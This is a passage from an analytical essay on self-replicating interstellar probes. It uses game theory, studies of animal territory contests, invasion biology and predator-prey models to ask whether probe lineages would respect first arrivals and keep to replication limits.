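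*IPv4 Address Conflict Detection* (Cheshire, 2008) describes a similar procedure for claiming an address on a local network. A computer waits for a random time, sends several queries at random intervals and listens for replies. If it detects another machine using or querying the address, it does not claim it. Two machines that check at the same time can therefore both withdraw. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, notes that Apple's Mac OS 9 would then pick another random address.

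Two machines can also end up with the same address if the link between them is down while both are checking, because each will treat the address as free. After the link recovers, a third machine that queries the address will get two replies, but the two occupants may still not have detected each other. A visiting probe that gets two answers from one system should therefore forward each answer to the other occupant.

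Cheshire also covers conflicts detected when two machines are already using the same address. A machine may defend its address with one announcement, but if another conflict follows soon afterwards, it normally has to stop using the address, because otherwise the two could keep sending competing announcements forever. Essential equipment may keep its address anyway, as long as it stops repeating its announcement and alerts a human administrator. If two factories were both exempt in this way, both would stay, and their administrator might be thousands of light years away.

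The procedure assumes that a message and its reply take no more than a second. Cheshire expects slower links to produce more late conflicts and suggests longer intervals for those links. A probe could easily wait that long. Withdrawal is much harder for a probe than for a computer, because a probe may not have the fuel to reach another star and would then have to stay without building. If both probes withdrew by mistake, they could draw new waiting times. With the 0.6 per cent failure rate above, two failures in a row would happen about once in 25,000 attempts.

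The losing probe could also serve as a spare. If the winner's factory failed, the spare would take over after the same grace period that applies to any lapsed claim. Until then it would be idle but still count toward any limit on total copies.

Probes from different lineages may have incompatible rules. If probe 3 comes from a lineage in which the lower number wins, and probe 7 from one in which the higher number wins, both will stay. If the rules are reversed, both will give way. When both stay, they have no shared procedure for settling the conflict, and whether either backs down will depend on what it stands to lose in a fight.

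## When respecting the first arrival is a stable rule

The makers of a probe lineage can order its probes to give way when they find a factory already running at their target star. But they can't give orders to a rival's probes, and an altered descendant of their own might not obey. In those cases, a rule that lets the first arrival keep the system will last only if probes that break it do worse than probes that follow it. Biologists have studied this problem since the 1970s because many animals leave a territory to its owner after little or no fighting.

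### The Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois game

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once everyone has adopted it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define it through payoffs, which they measure in expected offspring. If E(J, I) is the payoff to strategy J against strategy I, then I is stable when, for every alternative J, either

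E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly all its opponents play I, so the first condition is usually enough. The second applies when I and J do equally well against I, so the few encounters with J determine which strategy does better overall.

In the simplest contest, a Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove only makes threats, retreating if attacked. The prize is worth V and an injury costs C. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each expects (V - C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each on average. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that people often credit this game to the 1973 paper, although that paper argued for a "retaliator" that fights dangerously only if its opponent does.

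When the prize is worth 4 and an injury loses 10, neither Hawk nor Dove is stable alone. Hawks lose an average of 3 per encounter with each other, so a Dove does better among them, but a Hawk among Doves gains 4 per encounter while Doves average 2 with each other. The population settles at 40 per cent Hawks, where both strategies average 1.2 per encounter.

Maynard Smith and Parker then let the contestants notice which of them was there first. A third strategy, which biologists call Bourgeois, plays Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. Suppose each individual is the owner in half its encounters. Two Bourgeois players never fight, and each gets the prize half the time, so each earns V/2. A Hawk among them takes the prize freely as the owner but has to fight as the intruder, so it earns

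V/2 + (V - C)/4 = 3V/4 - C/4

The table compares the payoffs in a population that respects owners.

| Strategy | Payoff | Prize 4, injury cost 10 | Prize 12, injury cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 2 | 6 |
| Hawk | 3V/4 - C/4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Dove | V/4 | 1 | 3 |

Respect for owners is stable when the payoff, V, is less than the loss from injury, C, but Hawks invade when V is greater than C. For probes, the payoff could be the expected number of daughter probes each one launches, and the injury could be anything from damage to complete destruction.

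### Why not let the newcomer win?

The calculation also works with the roles swapped. If owners always yield and newcomers always attack, nobody fights, and each individual again earns an average of 2 when the prize is 4. In this population, a Hawk earns 0.5 and an individual that still respects owners earns -0.5. As the owner, that individual fights a newcomer that won't back down, for an average of -3, and as the newcomer it meets an owner that also yields, for an average of 2.

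Yet animals rarely follow the reverse convention, in which the owner retreats. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) know of only two species that do so systematically, a social spider and, in captivity, a fish called the goldeye.

A drawback of the reverse convention is that probes do not hold a place for long. If a probe needs 1,000 years to launch its daughters and rivals arrive at random once every 500 years on average, only about 14 per cent of probes would launch any before a newcomer evicted them. If rivals arrived once every 11,000 years on average, about 91 per cent would. The reverse convention might therefore work tolerably well if probes are thinly spread, but very badly in a crowded region.

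Unequal stakes also favour the owner. Only parts of Barlow's probe can travel, so an incumbent that leaves has to abandon its factory. Suppose the system is worth 12 to the incumbent and 4 to the newcomer, each is equally likely to win a fight, and the loser suffers damage worth 10. A newcomer that defies an owner-respecting rule expects (4 - 10)/2 = -3, so it should yield. Under the reverse rule, an incumbent that refuses to leave expects (12 - 10)/2 = 1, so it should stay and fight, which makes that rule unstable.

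Unequal strength has a similar effect. If the owner wins a fight with probability x, an intruder should yield when

C/V > (1 - x)/x

while the reverse rule is stable only when C/V > x/(1 - x). At equal odds, both thresholds are 1. If the owner wins 80 per cent of fights, respect needs an injury cost of only a quarter of the prize, and the reverse rule needs one of four times the prize. Even with a prize of 12 and a cost of 10, where the simple game favoured Hawks, respect becomes stable once the owner wins more than about 55 per cent of fights.

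Maynard Smith and Parker also ask which rule could arise in the first place. In a version of the contest won by whoever waits longer, a population that ignores ownership can start to favour the side with more at stake, but not the side with less. That argument is weaker for probes, because their makers could choose either rule at launch. In the first example, two lineages with opposite rules would each average -0.5 per encounter with the other, compared with 2 if they had the same rule.

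### Losers with nowhere else to go

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objects to treating V and C as fixed numbers, as we have so far, because both depend on how everyone else behaves. The cost of losing is the number of offspring an animal can expect if it retreats, minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. If everyone respects owners and vacant territories are rare, an animal will probably never breed if it retreats, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting to the death. Respect also makes a territory more valuable, since whoever wins it will keep it for a long time.

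Suppose a probe reaches a system already occupied by an equally strong probe. The system would let one probe launch 10 daughters, and a fight would last until one probe is destroyed. Fighting gives the newcomer an even chance of 10 daughters, or 5 on average. If it could expect 7 daughters by going elsewhere, it stands to gain 3 by winning and lose 7 by losing, so it should leave. If it could expect only 2 elsewhere, it stands to gain 8 and lose 2, so it should attack.

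Grafen calls this the desperado effect. He expects it to undermine respect for owners when territories last for some time, breeding requires a territory and vacancies are rare. Probes would meet the first two conditions almost everywhere, because factories may last a very long time and a probe can't copy itself without material. The third would hold only behind the expansion front, where most newcomers will find a system occupied, so the rule is weakest there.

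Desperate fighting is well documented in nature. Leimar and McNamara describe newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and across species their injuries are worse where fewer females emerge. Leimar and McNamara conclude that whether animals fight dangerously depends more on the loser's prospects after the contest than on any threat of retaliation.

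Grafen's argument covers any rule that leaves some individuals permanently on the losing side, which he calls a divisive asymmetry. Deference to older animals is different, because the young will be old one day and so have something to lose by fighting now. Keeping the newcomer as a spare, to take over if the factory fails, would likewise give it something to lose by fighting. How much it has to lose depends on its chance of outlasting the factory. If the factory lasts a million years on average and the spare 100,000, each with a constant risk of failure, that chance is only 9 per cent. If their average lifetimes are equal, it is 50 per cent.

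### When fighting creates vacancies

Kokko and colleagues agree that the payoffs must depend on everyone's behaviour, but they show that this can also make respect more stable. In their model, owners breed and "floaters" look for territories. Some territories become vacant when their owners die, and floaters also visit occupied ones, where the owner is willing to fight with probability x and the floater with probability y. The number of floaters per territory settles at

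n = (1 - μ_T) / (μ_F + νxyδ)

Here μ_T and μ_F are the death rates of owners and floaters from causes other than fighting, ν is the number of occupied territories each floater visits per unit of time, and δ is the chance that the loser of a fight dies. The unit of time is how long an owner takes to produce one offspring.

In one of their examples, both death rates are 0.5, ν is 10 and δ is 0.5. If floaters never challenge owners, there is one floater per territory, and each finds vacancies at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If everyone always fights, there is only one floater for every 11 territories, and the rate rises to 8, because fights kill owners as well as rival floaters. A floater therefore benefits more from waiting when the others fight more. Owners benefit more from defending a territory when challengers are few, because the territory is then worth more.

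The population can therefore settle on partial respect, in which owners always defend and floaters challenge them only some of the time. Kokko and colleagues picked 1,000 random sets of death rates and other conditions and started each population with everyone fighting. In 398 cases, they kept fighting. In 592, the floaters came to respect owners fully or partly, and in 10 the reverse convention evolved. In those 10 cases, owners died on average 44 times as fast as floaters. The reverse convention can also be stable under other conditions in the model, but populations that start by fighting rarely reach it.

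These counts depend on the ranges the team drew its numbers from, so they don't give the odds for any real species, let alone for probes. Constant fighting persists most easily when floaters die quickly, owners live long and floaters rarely reach another territory. A probe stranded beside a long-lived factory faces these conditions.

Differences in strength matter surprisingly little in the model. In one comparison, floaters challenge owners in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals are equally strong, and in about 23 per cent when half of newborns are strong and strong animals always beat weak ones.

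### The butterfly experiments

Nick Davies's 1978 study of speckled wood butterflies is a much-cited test of respect for owners. He told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he marked several hundred butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in July and August 1976. Males perched in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where females were easier to find. When another male intruded, the two flew in a spiral for a few seconds, and the intruder always left.

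Davies then removed owners and kept them in a net. Each time, another male came down from the treetops and took over the patch. When he released the original owner, the newcomer won every contest, even after only a minute or two on a patch the original owner had held for hours. To check that the net hadn't weakened the owners, he released some onto empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied.

He also tried to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing, and succeeded five times. Both males had settled there by the time they met, and they fought far more fiercely than usual.

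Maynard Smith and Parker report similar results in other animals. Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and damaged each other. Kummer gave a male hamadryas baboon 15 minutes alone with a strange female while a second male watched. The second male then didn't interfere with the pair. When Kummer reversed the males' roles and used a different female, the first arrival again kept her, so a fixed difference in strength between the males can't explain both results.

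Later work on the speckled wood contradicted Davies. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunlit patches. Encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. University of Maryland's *Do ownership conventions really exist?* reports that in Sweden, returning owners fought long battles and usually won.

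Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, re-examined the question in the same species and concluded that the butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary cue, like a coin toss. According to Kokko and colleagues' description of the results, naturally more aggressive males tend to accumulate as owners. Leimar and McNamara also cite an experiment in a large outdoor cage, in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests and won more often. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents got about twice as many matings as non-residents.

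One or both males may not know they are in a contest. *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* argues that males of that species circle each other because neither can tell what the other insect is.

Davies now thinks he was too quick to treat ownership as an arbitrary convention. The patches in his study of speckled wood butterflies were plentiful and short-lived, and most of the males in the treetops eventually got one, so a serious fight was not worthwhile. Grafen had already noted that his own objection does not apply to the speckled wood, for much the same reasons. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that ownership alone settles contests, but they fit the idea that animals yield readily when they can soon find another place.

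Counting fights doesn't settle the dispute either. Kokko and colleagues mention a study of cichlid fish that left out encounters in which the intruder simply retreated, which made up 95 per cent of the total. Leaving out these retreats hides intruders' respect for owners. Grafen warns of the opposite error, overstating that respect, because an animal that visits many territories looking for a vacancy or a weak owner will seem to lose many contests before its one real fight.

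### When both sides think they were first

The five fights that Davies provoked show that two sides may fight when each has reason to regard itself as the owner. To see how often this can happen before a convention becomes unstable, suppose that each side independently misjudges its role with probability e, and that when both yield, one of them gets the prize at random.

| Owner's judgement | Newcomer's judgement | Probability | Result | Average payoff per side |
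|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | (1 - e)^2 | Newcomer yields | V/2 |
| Right | Wrong | e(1 - e) | Fight | (V - C)/2 |
| Wrong | Right | e(1 - e) | Both yield | V/2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | e^2 | Owner yields | V/2 |

Only the second case reduces the average, so a Bourgeois player among its own kind earns

V/2 - e(1 - e)C/2

A Hawk still earns 3V/4 - C/4 and a Dove V/4, because their opponents still attack half the time. The convention can resist both of them when

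2e(1 - e) < V/C < 1 - 2e(1 - e)

| Chance of misjudging the role | Bourgeois payoff, prize 4 | Bourgeois payoff, prize 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 1.95 | 4.45 |
| 10% | 1.55 | 4.05 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 3.45 |
| *Hawk, at any error rate* | *0.50* | *4.25* |
| *Dove, at any error rate* | *1.00* | *2.25* |

The injury cost is 10 throughout. With a prize of 4, the convention survives until each side misjudges whether it is the owner about 28 per cent of the time. Doves then invade, because even an individual that thinks it is the owner runs too great a risk of meeting another that thinks the same. With a prize of 9, close to the injury cost, Hawks invade at an error rate of just over 5 per cent.

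A factory that has run for centuries is unlikely to misidentify itself as the newcomer, so among probes most errors would be the newcomer's. If only the newcomer errs, with probability f, the Bourgeois payoff is V/2 - fC/2. The surveys with a blind spot described earlier had a 22.5 per cent chance of missing an occupant, so f is 0.225. With a prize of 4, Bourgeois then earns 0.875 and Dove earns 0.775, so the convention is only just stable. Forged claims would cause more errors.

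This may overstate the harm, because a newcomer that discovers its mistake early can still yield. If it has already built a factory, both sides have something to defend and a genuine record of settling a system that looked vacant. A shared tie-breaker, such as the arrival date, could prevent the fight. Maynard Smith and Parker find that a cue can settle contests even if it poorly predicts who would win, as long as both sides can read it accurately.

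### What would make a probe give way

The same reasoning gives a test for a probe facing an incumbent. Let x be the chance that the incumbent wins, q the chance that the newcomer could find another vacant system, and r the value of that system relative to this one. If a fight destroys the loser, the newcomer does better to give way when

q × r > 1 - x

If all systems are equally valuable, their value cancels out, so fighting is no more likely in a rich galaxy than in a poor one. But if one system contains ten times as much of a scarce element as its neighbours, r is 0.1, and even a newcomer certain of finding another system should fight unless the incumbent has more than a 90% chance of winning.

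The test also depends on fights being dangerous. If a beaten newcomer could fly on unharmed, it would lose nothing by attacking first, and respect would break down whatever the other numbers were. Respect is more stable if fighting would damage the system. If it would ruin half the system's value, the right-hand side of the test is halved. But a war between factories would hardly reduce the ore in an asteroid belt, so this deters only a newcomer that wants the factory itself.

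A newcomer's chance of reaching another target depends mainly on fuel. A probe that has just braked may have none left, but the incumbent could let it mine enough to leave. The table applies to a newcomer that can refuel at every stop, survives nine flights in ten, recognises every vacant system and values all systems equally.

| Share of systems occupied | Chance of eventually finding a vacancy | Newcomer should yield if the incumbent's chance of winning is above |
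|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 9 in 10 | 47% | 53% |
| 99 in 100 | 8% | 92% |
| Any share, with no fuel to leave | 0 | No chance short of certainty |

Refuelling a rival would be a form of defence that takes few resources in all but the most crowded regions. A lineage that banned visitors from using any local material would give them a reason to fight.

An incumbent that has had centuries to prepare should usually have the advantage. It has a factory, knows the system and can see a newcomer braking for years before it arrives. Davies mentions an experiment in which John Krebs removed great tits from their territories and let intruders stay for various lengths of time before he released the owners. The longer the intruders had been there, the harder they were to dislodge. The intruders may have come to value the territory more, whereas a factory could build defences, though a strict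 resource quota would limit how many.

But the attacker has a large advantage, because a ten-million-tonne probe that doesn't brake hits with the energy of about ten million one-megaton bombs. The impact destroys the probe, so a lone newcomer gains nothing, but a lineage that sent two probes could use the first to destroy the factory and the second to settle. The incumbent could protect its factory by spreading the machines across several bodies, but this takes time. An incumbent that arrived only a few decades before its rival would have neither finished the factory nor spread out its machines, and its chance of winning might be little better than even.

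## Competition between lineages that obey limits and lineages that do not

A probe that gives way to an incumbent may do well in that encounter, but its lineage can still dwindle over hundreds of generations. If another lineage has no limits, the two also compete for unoccupied systems. A small difference in the number of daughter probes or the length of each stop then has a large effect, because it recurs in every replication cycle.

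### Two lineages at one front

Suppose that a restrained and an unrestrained lineage spread outward together from near the centre of the galaxy. Both make Barlow's 100-light-year hops, so they reach the edge, 50,000 light years away, after 500 hops. Their daughters arrive at the same time among the same vacant systems, and the first probe to reach a system keeps it. Each lineage therefore gains systems in proportion to the probes it sends. If the restrained lineage holds a share p of the front, and each of its sites launches k times as many probes as a rival site, its share after the next hop is

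kp / (kp + 1 - p)

Each hop multiplies the ratio of restrained to unrestrained sites by k. The table shows the restrained lineage's share of the front if it starts with half.

| Launches per site, compared with the rival | After 10 hops | After 100 hops | After 500 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 26% | 0.003% | Effectively none |
| 50% | 0.1% | Effectively none | Effectively none |

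Behind the front, the shares change much more slowly. If incumbents keep their systems, each region keeps the mix it had when the front passed. A lineage that launches 90 per cent as many probes as its rival would hold about half the systems near home, but only about 0.06 per cent of the whole galaxy, treated as a flat disc. The mix near home changes only when factories fail and newcomers replace them. If factories last a million years on average, the mix there changes about as much in ten million years as it does at the front in ten hops, which take 110,000 years.

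Pausing puts a restrained lineage at a greater disadvantage than launching fewer probes. If the lineage spends 1,600 years on surveys at each stop, its daughter probes arrive 1,600 years late, and the rival may already have filled every system within reach. The daughters could still be first to a star that is at least 16 light years closer to their own parent than to the rival's, because a probe flies 16 light years in 1,600 years. But the delay grows with each hop, and after seven hops the restrained lineage is more than 100 light years behind.

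The lineages might instead start from separate homes, 1,000 light years apart. The surveys slow the restrained front to 87 per cent of its rival's speed, so the rival would eventually enclose the restrained lineage in a region about 7,300 light years across, or half a per cent of the galaxy's area. If the restrained lineage paused for only about 110 years per cycle, it would be 1 per cent slower than its rival, which would reach the edge of the galaxy before it could surround the restrained lineage. The restrained lineage would then occupy about 40 per cent of the galaxy's area.

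### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that any long expansion will end up with the fastest colonists at its edge. He assumes that colonies differ in their aims and act independently, and that nobody can enforce ownership of a vacant system, so the first arrival takes it. Like Barlow, he works out the front's speed by dividing the distance of each flight, x, by the time between generations, T, though his T also includes the time a craft needs to stop. The expected number of craft that a colony delivers to new systems is

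G = R / (C x A)

Here R is the material the colony has gathered, C is the material each craft requires, and A is the number of craft that must leave for one to arrive.

If G is above 1 at the front, a colony can launch slightly sooner, or send its craft slightly farther, and still replace itself. Its descendants then pull ahead of the rest. This continues until the colonies at the front have the highest x/T that still keeps G at 1. At that point, only one craft from each colony survives to found another. Barlow's probes are far from this limit because more than nine in ten arrive, so a competing lineage could gain speed by accepting heavier losses.

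Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He expects few colonists to stay far behind the front, and those few to hurry after it. The colonists would leave behind any material that takes too long to turn into new craft, which a slower wave could use. According to Hanson, a second wave from the same origin reaches half the volume of the first if it travels at 79 per cent of the speed, because 0.79 cubed is about one half, and two thirds if it travels at 87 per cent. A restrained lineage might therefore survive on leftovers, but Hanson did not analyse slower waves in detail, and he left out variations in how hard systems are to defend.

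Selection would not remove every occupancy check either. In Hanson's model, a craft that heads for an occupied system is wasted, so colonists put more effort into finding vacant ones as these become scarce. If P is the fraction of systems that are occupied, the chance Q of reaching a vacant one follows from

(1 - Q) / Q = ε x P / (1 - P)

where ε is the chance that an occupied system looks vacant, divided by the chance that a vacant one does. When nine systems in ten are occupied, cutting ε from 0.225 to 0.03 raises Q from 0.33 to 0.79. Even a lineage with no restraint would want that improvement, unless it could evict the occupants or build beside them.

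### Faster toads at the front

Biologists have observed this kind of selection in cane toads, which people brought from Hawai'i to north-eastern Australia in 1935 to control insect pests. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the toads spread across tropical Australia, the distance they moved rose from about 20 to 200 metres a day, and the north-western front sped up from less than 15 to more than 50 kilometres a year. In each generation, only the toads that travel farthest reach the edge and breed there, a process biologists call spatial sorting. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that toads bred in the laboratory inherit their parents' speed and straighter paths, so local conditions alone do not explain the difference.

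*Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) tested the idea by letting bean beetles spread through laboratory habitats and disrupting the sorting in some of them. After ten generations, the beetles had spread 8.9 per cent farther where sorting was left intact. Their spread was also 41 times as variable, so a forecast for any single front could be badly wrong.

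The toads did not speed up everywhere. In Hawai'i, they had little vacant habitat to move into, and porous volcanic soil made long journeys risky. On Australia's east coast, cold nights probably held back the southern front. Probes would usually have more vacant stars ahead of them until they neared the galaxy's edge, so their situation would be more like that of the north-western toads.

But sorting requires differences that offspring inherit. Unlike toads, which vary from the start, the probes of one lineage might be almost identical. If copying is as reliable as Wiley expects, sorting would act mainly between lineages that different makers launched.

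Shine and colleagues found that the toads first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and only later began to move farther each night. Giving up a shelter takes only a small change in behaviour. Similarly, a probe would probably need a much smaller alteration to skip the surveys than to build a better engine, so the pause may be one of the first restraints to disappear.

### Could predators catch the front?

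An unrestrained lineage might also take its rivals' machines as a convenient source of refined material. Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, suggest that probes could evolve to prey on one another. The resulting food chain would slow their growth and spread through the galaxy. They credit the idea of predation to S. R. Palumbi and admit that nobody can choose the numbers for such a model with much confidence.

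Wiley replies that predators first have to catch their prey. Probes at the front fly outward at full speed and are vulnerable only when they stop to replicate, but the predators have to stop to replicate too. A predator that stopped less often might overtake the prey in one direction, but not in every direction at once. If it arose east of the home world, it could not catch the western front before that front reached the galaxy's edge. Wiley concedes that predators could leave a "shadow", a region beyond them that the original probes never reach, and that enough separate outbreaks could surround the home world. He considers so many mutations unlikely.

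Wiley's reply works only if the prey move as fast as the predators, and a lineage that spends 1,600 years on surveys at every stop would be slower than predators that skipped them. Predators that started 1,000 light years behind would catch up after about 870,000 years. Even at equal speeds, a predator that arose at the front would have no distance to make up. The prey would not be safe after filling the galaxy either, since perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey, as Wiley accepts.

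Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated the two populations on a network of 500 fixed stars. At each star, with R prey and P predators, both in thousands,

dR/dt = b_R x R x (1 - R/K) - d_R x R x P - outflow + inflow

dP/dt = b_P x P x R - d_P x P - outflow + inflow

The first term in each equation represents growth. Prey can grow to a carrying capacity K, while predators grow only by eating prey. The second term represents losses, of prey to predators and of predators to other causes. The flow between two stars falls as the distance between them increases.

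In Forgan's main run, b_R is 0.6, d_R is 1.33, K is 20, and b_P and d_P are both 1, with time in millions of years. The populations oscillate at first and then settle. Without the flows, the equilibrium is 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star. When Forgan varied the growth rate or the carrying capacity from star to star, the totals kept oscillating, but the prey survived in every run.

Forgan asked whether predators could explain why nobody has seen any probes, and he concluded that too many prey would remain. The prey lineage still does poorly, because 1,000 is only a twentieth of what each star could support. The model does not test Wiley's point about the front, because both populations start at the same star. Its predators cannot use ore, so they need the prey to survive.

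### Mutants that also eat ore

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, drop that last assumption. They expect a mutant that preys on its ancestors to go on using ordinary material as well. With x original probes and y mutants, their equations are

dx/dt = αx - βxy - Bx

dy/dt = δxy - γy + Ay + Bx

The original probes grow at rate α, lose βxy to predation and turn into mutants at rate B. The mutants gain δxy from predation, die at rate γ and grow on ordinary material at rate A. In the main example, α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, B = 0.01 and A = 0.95, in unspecified units of time.

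The original probes decline whenever y exceeds (α - B)/β, or 1.98 in this example. Because A is greater than γ, the mutants keep increasing even with nothing to prey on, so they can always pass that number. The original probes die out and the mutants multiply without limit. The same happens if B is zero and the mutation occurs only once.

The extinction of the original probes depends on the predation term. With β at 0.5, each mutant destroys half of all the original probes per unit of time, wherever they are, which is impossible across a galaxy. If the original probes could defend themselves perfectly, β and δ would be zero. The original probes would then grow at 0.99 against the mutants' 0.75, and mutants would settle at about 4 per cent of the total. So these equations show that mutants would win if they could reach and consume the original probes, but not that they would outbreed them.

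Chen and colleagues advise designers against an obvious precaution, a "kill" code that stops a new probe from gathering material if it has changed too much to recognise its ancestors as kin. They reason that the code would link recognition and foraging, which ought to be independent. One mutation could then affect both, and might produce a mutant that feeds only on the original probes. In the equations, A would be zero, and the two populations would cycle or settle at fixed numbers instead of growing exponentially.

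That is a failure only if the aim is to have as many probes as possible, as Chen and colleagues assume. For a lineage with limits, it is the better outcome, since the original probes survive and the total stays bounded. Leaving out the code would make unrestrained mutants more likely to replace them.

The warning about linked systems is still sensible, but a designer could heed it and keep the precaution. The parent factory could compare each finished copy with the original design and refuse to start one that differs. This check would not use the copy's own recognition software, so a fault in that software could not disable it. The check would not help if the factory's checker had changed, and it would do nothing about damage after launch.

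### Defending systems

Behind the front, a restrained lineage has to defend the systems it holds. If its neighbours are unrestrained sites that each launch ten probes per 11,000-year cycle, and those probes land anywhere, an average system receives about ten of them per cycle. An incumbent that defeats 99 per cent of attackers has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one cycle, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten. It would have to defeat 99.92 per cent to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

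Probes like Hanson's would mostly fly on towards the front, so the real number of attacks might be much lower. Defence takes material, which a strict quota might not allow. It need not delay expansion at the front, though, because a site can launch its daughter probes first and fortify itself afterwards.

### Policing other probes

A restrained lineage could also send police probes to destroy factories that break the rules. If a police probe is waiting d light years from such a factory, the news takes d years to reach it, and the flight at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes another 100d years. The probe must start within 9.9 light years to arrive before the factory launches its daughters, 1,000 years after it was founded. At the stellar density Barlow uses, only about 15 stars are that close.

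If the daughters escape, police probes with the same engines will never catch them while they keep moving. A radio warning would reach a system 100 light years away 9,900 years before the daughters do, which gives an incumbent there plenty of time to prepare, but systems beyond the front have no incumbent to warn.

The lineage might instead surround the rogue region with a belt of defended systems. The belt would have to be at least as wide as the longest hop, or probes could cross it in one hop. A region 300 light years in radius would contain about 405,000 systems, and a belt 100 light years wide around it would contain about 555,000. *The spread of non‐native species* warns that local containment can fail when new arrivals come from sources outside the area that managers monitor, and a single rogue probe that hopped past the belt would be such a source.

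Surrounding rogue probes with sites that do not launch probes is unlikely to contain them for long. Wiley examined a model by Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that expands. Expansion eventually stops because non-expanding colonies surround the expanding ones. When Wiley gave colonies a 1 per cent chance per time step of switching type, expansion resumed and, given enough time, reached every site.

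Policing need not reduce the number of daughters at the front, because the occupancy rule already leaves idle probes in full regions, and these could serve as police. But a police probe can destroy other probes and is authorized to decide which ones are rogue. If its recognition software failed, it would become the predator that Chyba and Hand describe.

### Starting early and making longer hops

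A large enough head start would leave nothing for a rival to claim. The lineage that pauses for surveys would need 6.3 million years to spread from the centre of the galaxy to the edge. It loses 1,600 years at each of 500 hops, so a lead of 800,000 years would be enough against a rival from the same home world. But everyone at home would have to refrain from launching a rival for that long. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the future mix of behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A head start also would not protect a lineage from an altered descendant that is already at its front.

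Longer hops would help with both problems. *Space races* points out that Hanson's short settlement distances allow many more generations of selection than long-range settlement does. With hops of 1,000 light years, probes would reach the edge in 50 generations instead of 500. The surveys would slow the front by only 1.6 per cent, and it would move faster than an unrestrained front that made 100-light-year hops. However, more probes would be lost. If a tenth are lost every 100 light years, only 35 per cent survive the flight, so each arrival takes about three launches. An unrestrained rival could make longer hops too, but its advantage would be much smaller.

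### Limits that cost little at the front

A lineage could also apply its limits mainly behind the front, where they reduce its share less. A resource quota might never slow an advance, since 1 per cent of the asteroid belt is enough for 2.4 billion of Barlow's probes. A local cap would not slow it either, as long as the cap did not count daughter probes waiting for launch.

The occupancy rule causes little delay where nearly every system is vacant. In the earlier example, a probe could build without a survey if the chance of an occupant was below 4.8 per cent, so it would need the long surveys only in more crowded regions.

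A lineage that obeys a limit on its total number of copies stops expanding once it reaches that limit, leaving every system that is still vacant to its unrestrained rival.

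## Holding to a total number of copies across light years

Machines within one star system can adjust to each other's numbers in hours or days, but radio signals take years to travel between systems, so machines spread over many systems cannot quickly detect that their lineage has reached its total copy limit. A count kept in the home system would be out of date. Each new factory would report by radio, and the home system would broadcast an order to stop when the reported total reached the limit, but the lineage would keep growing until the order arrived.

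### How far a central count overshoots

Suppose the front moves outward at speed v, and the lineage reaches its limit when the front is R light years from home. That happens R/v years after launch. The news takes R/c years to reach home, where c is the speed of light. The stop order leaves at once and catches the front T years after launch, when both are the same distance from home:

v x T = c x (T - R/v - R/c)

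With b standing for v/c, solving for T and multiplying by v gives the distance at which the front halts:

R x (1 + b) / (1 - b)

If stars are evenly spread, the number of systems behind the front grows with the cube of the distance the front has travelled, or with the square once that distance is much greater than the thickness of the galaxy's disc.

| Front speed (b) | Final distance, compared with R | Final total, compared with the limit | The same in a thin disc |
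|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

Barlow's front moves at about 0.9 per cent of the speed of light, so in the disc it would overshoot by 3.7 per cent. If the front reaches the limit at 10,000 light years, with one factory per star, the limit is about 16 billion factories and the excess is about 600 million. The home system could avoid this excess, if the front's speed were known, by sending the order when the reported total was about 4 per cent below the limit.

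The formula assumes that the front advances at the same steady speed in every direction, that every report arrives, and that probes obey the order as soon as they receive it, even in flight. Its most important assumption is that factories behind the front build nothing more. The order arrives 2R/(c - v) years after the lineage reaches its limit, or about 20,200 years in this example, which is long enough for one or two more of Barlow's cycles. Under the occupancy rule, those cycles add only a few per cent to the total, because probes can build only in the thin shell of new systems that the front reaches. Without the rule, at ten launches per site, the total would grow by a factor of ten to a hundred.

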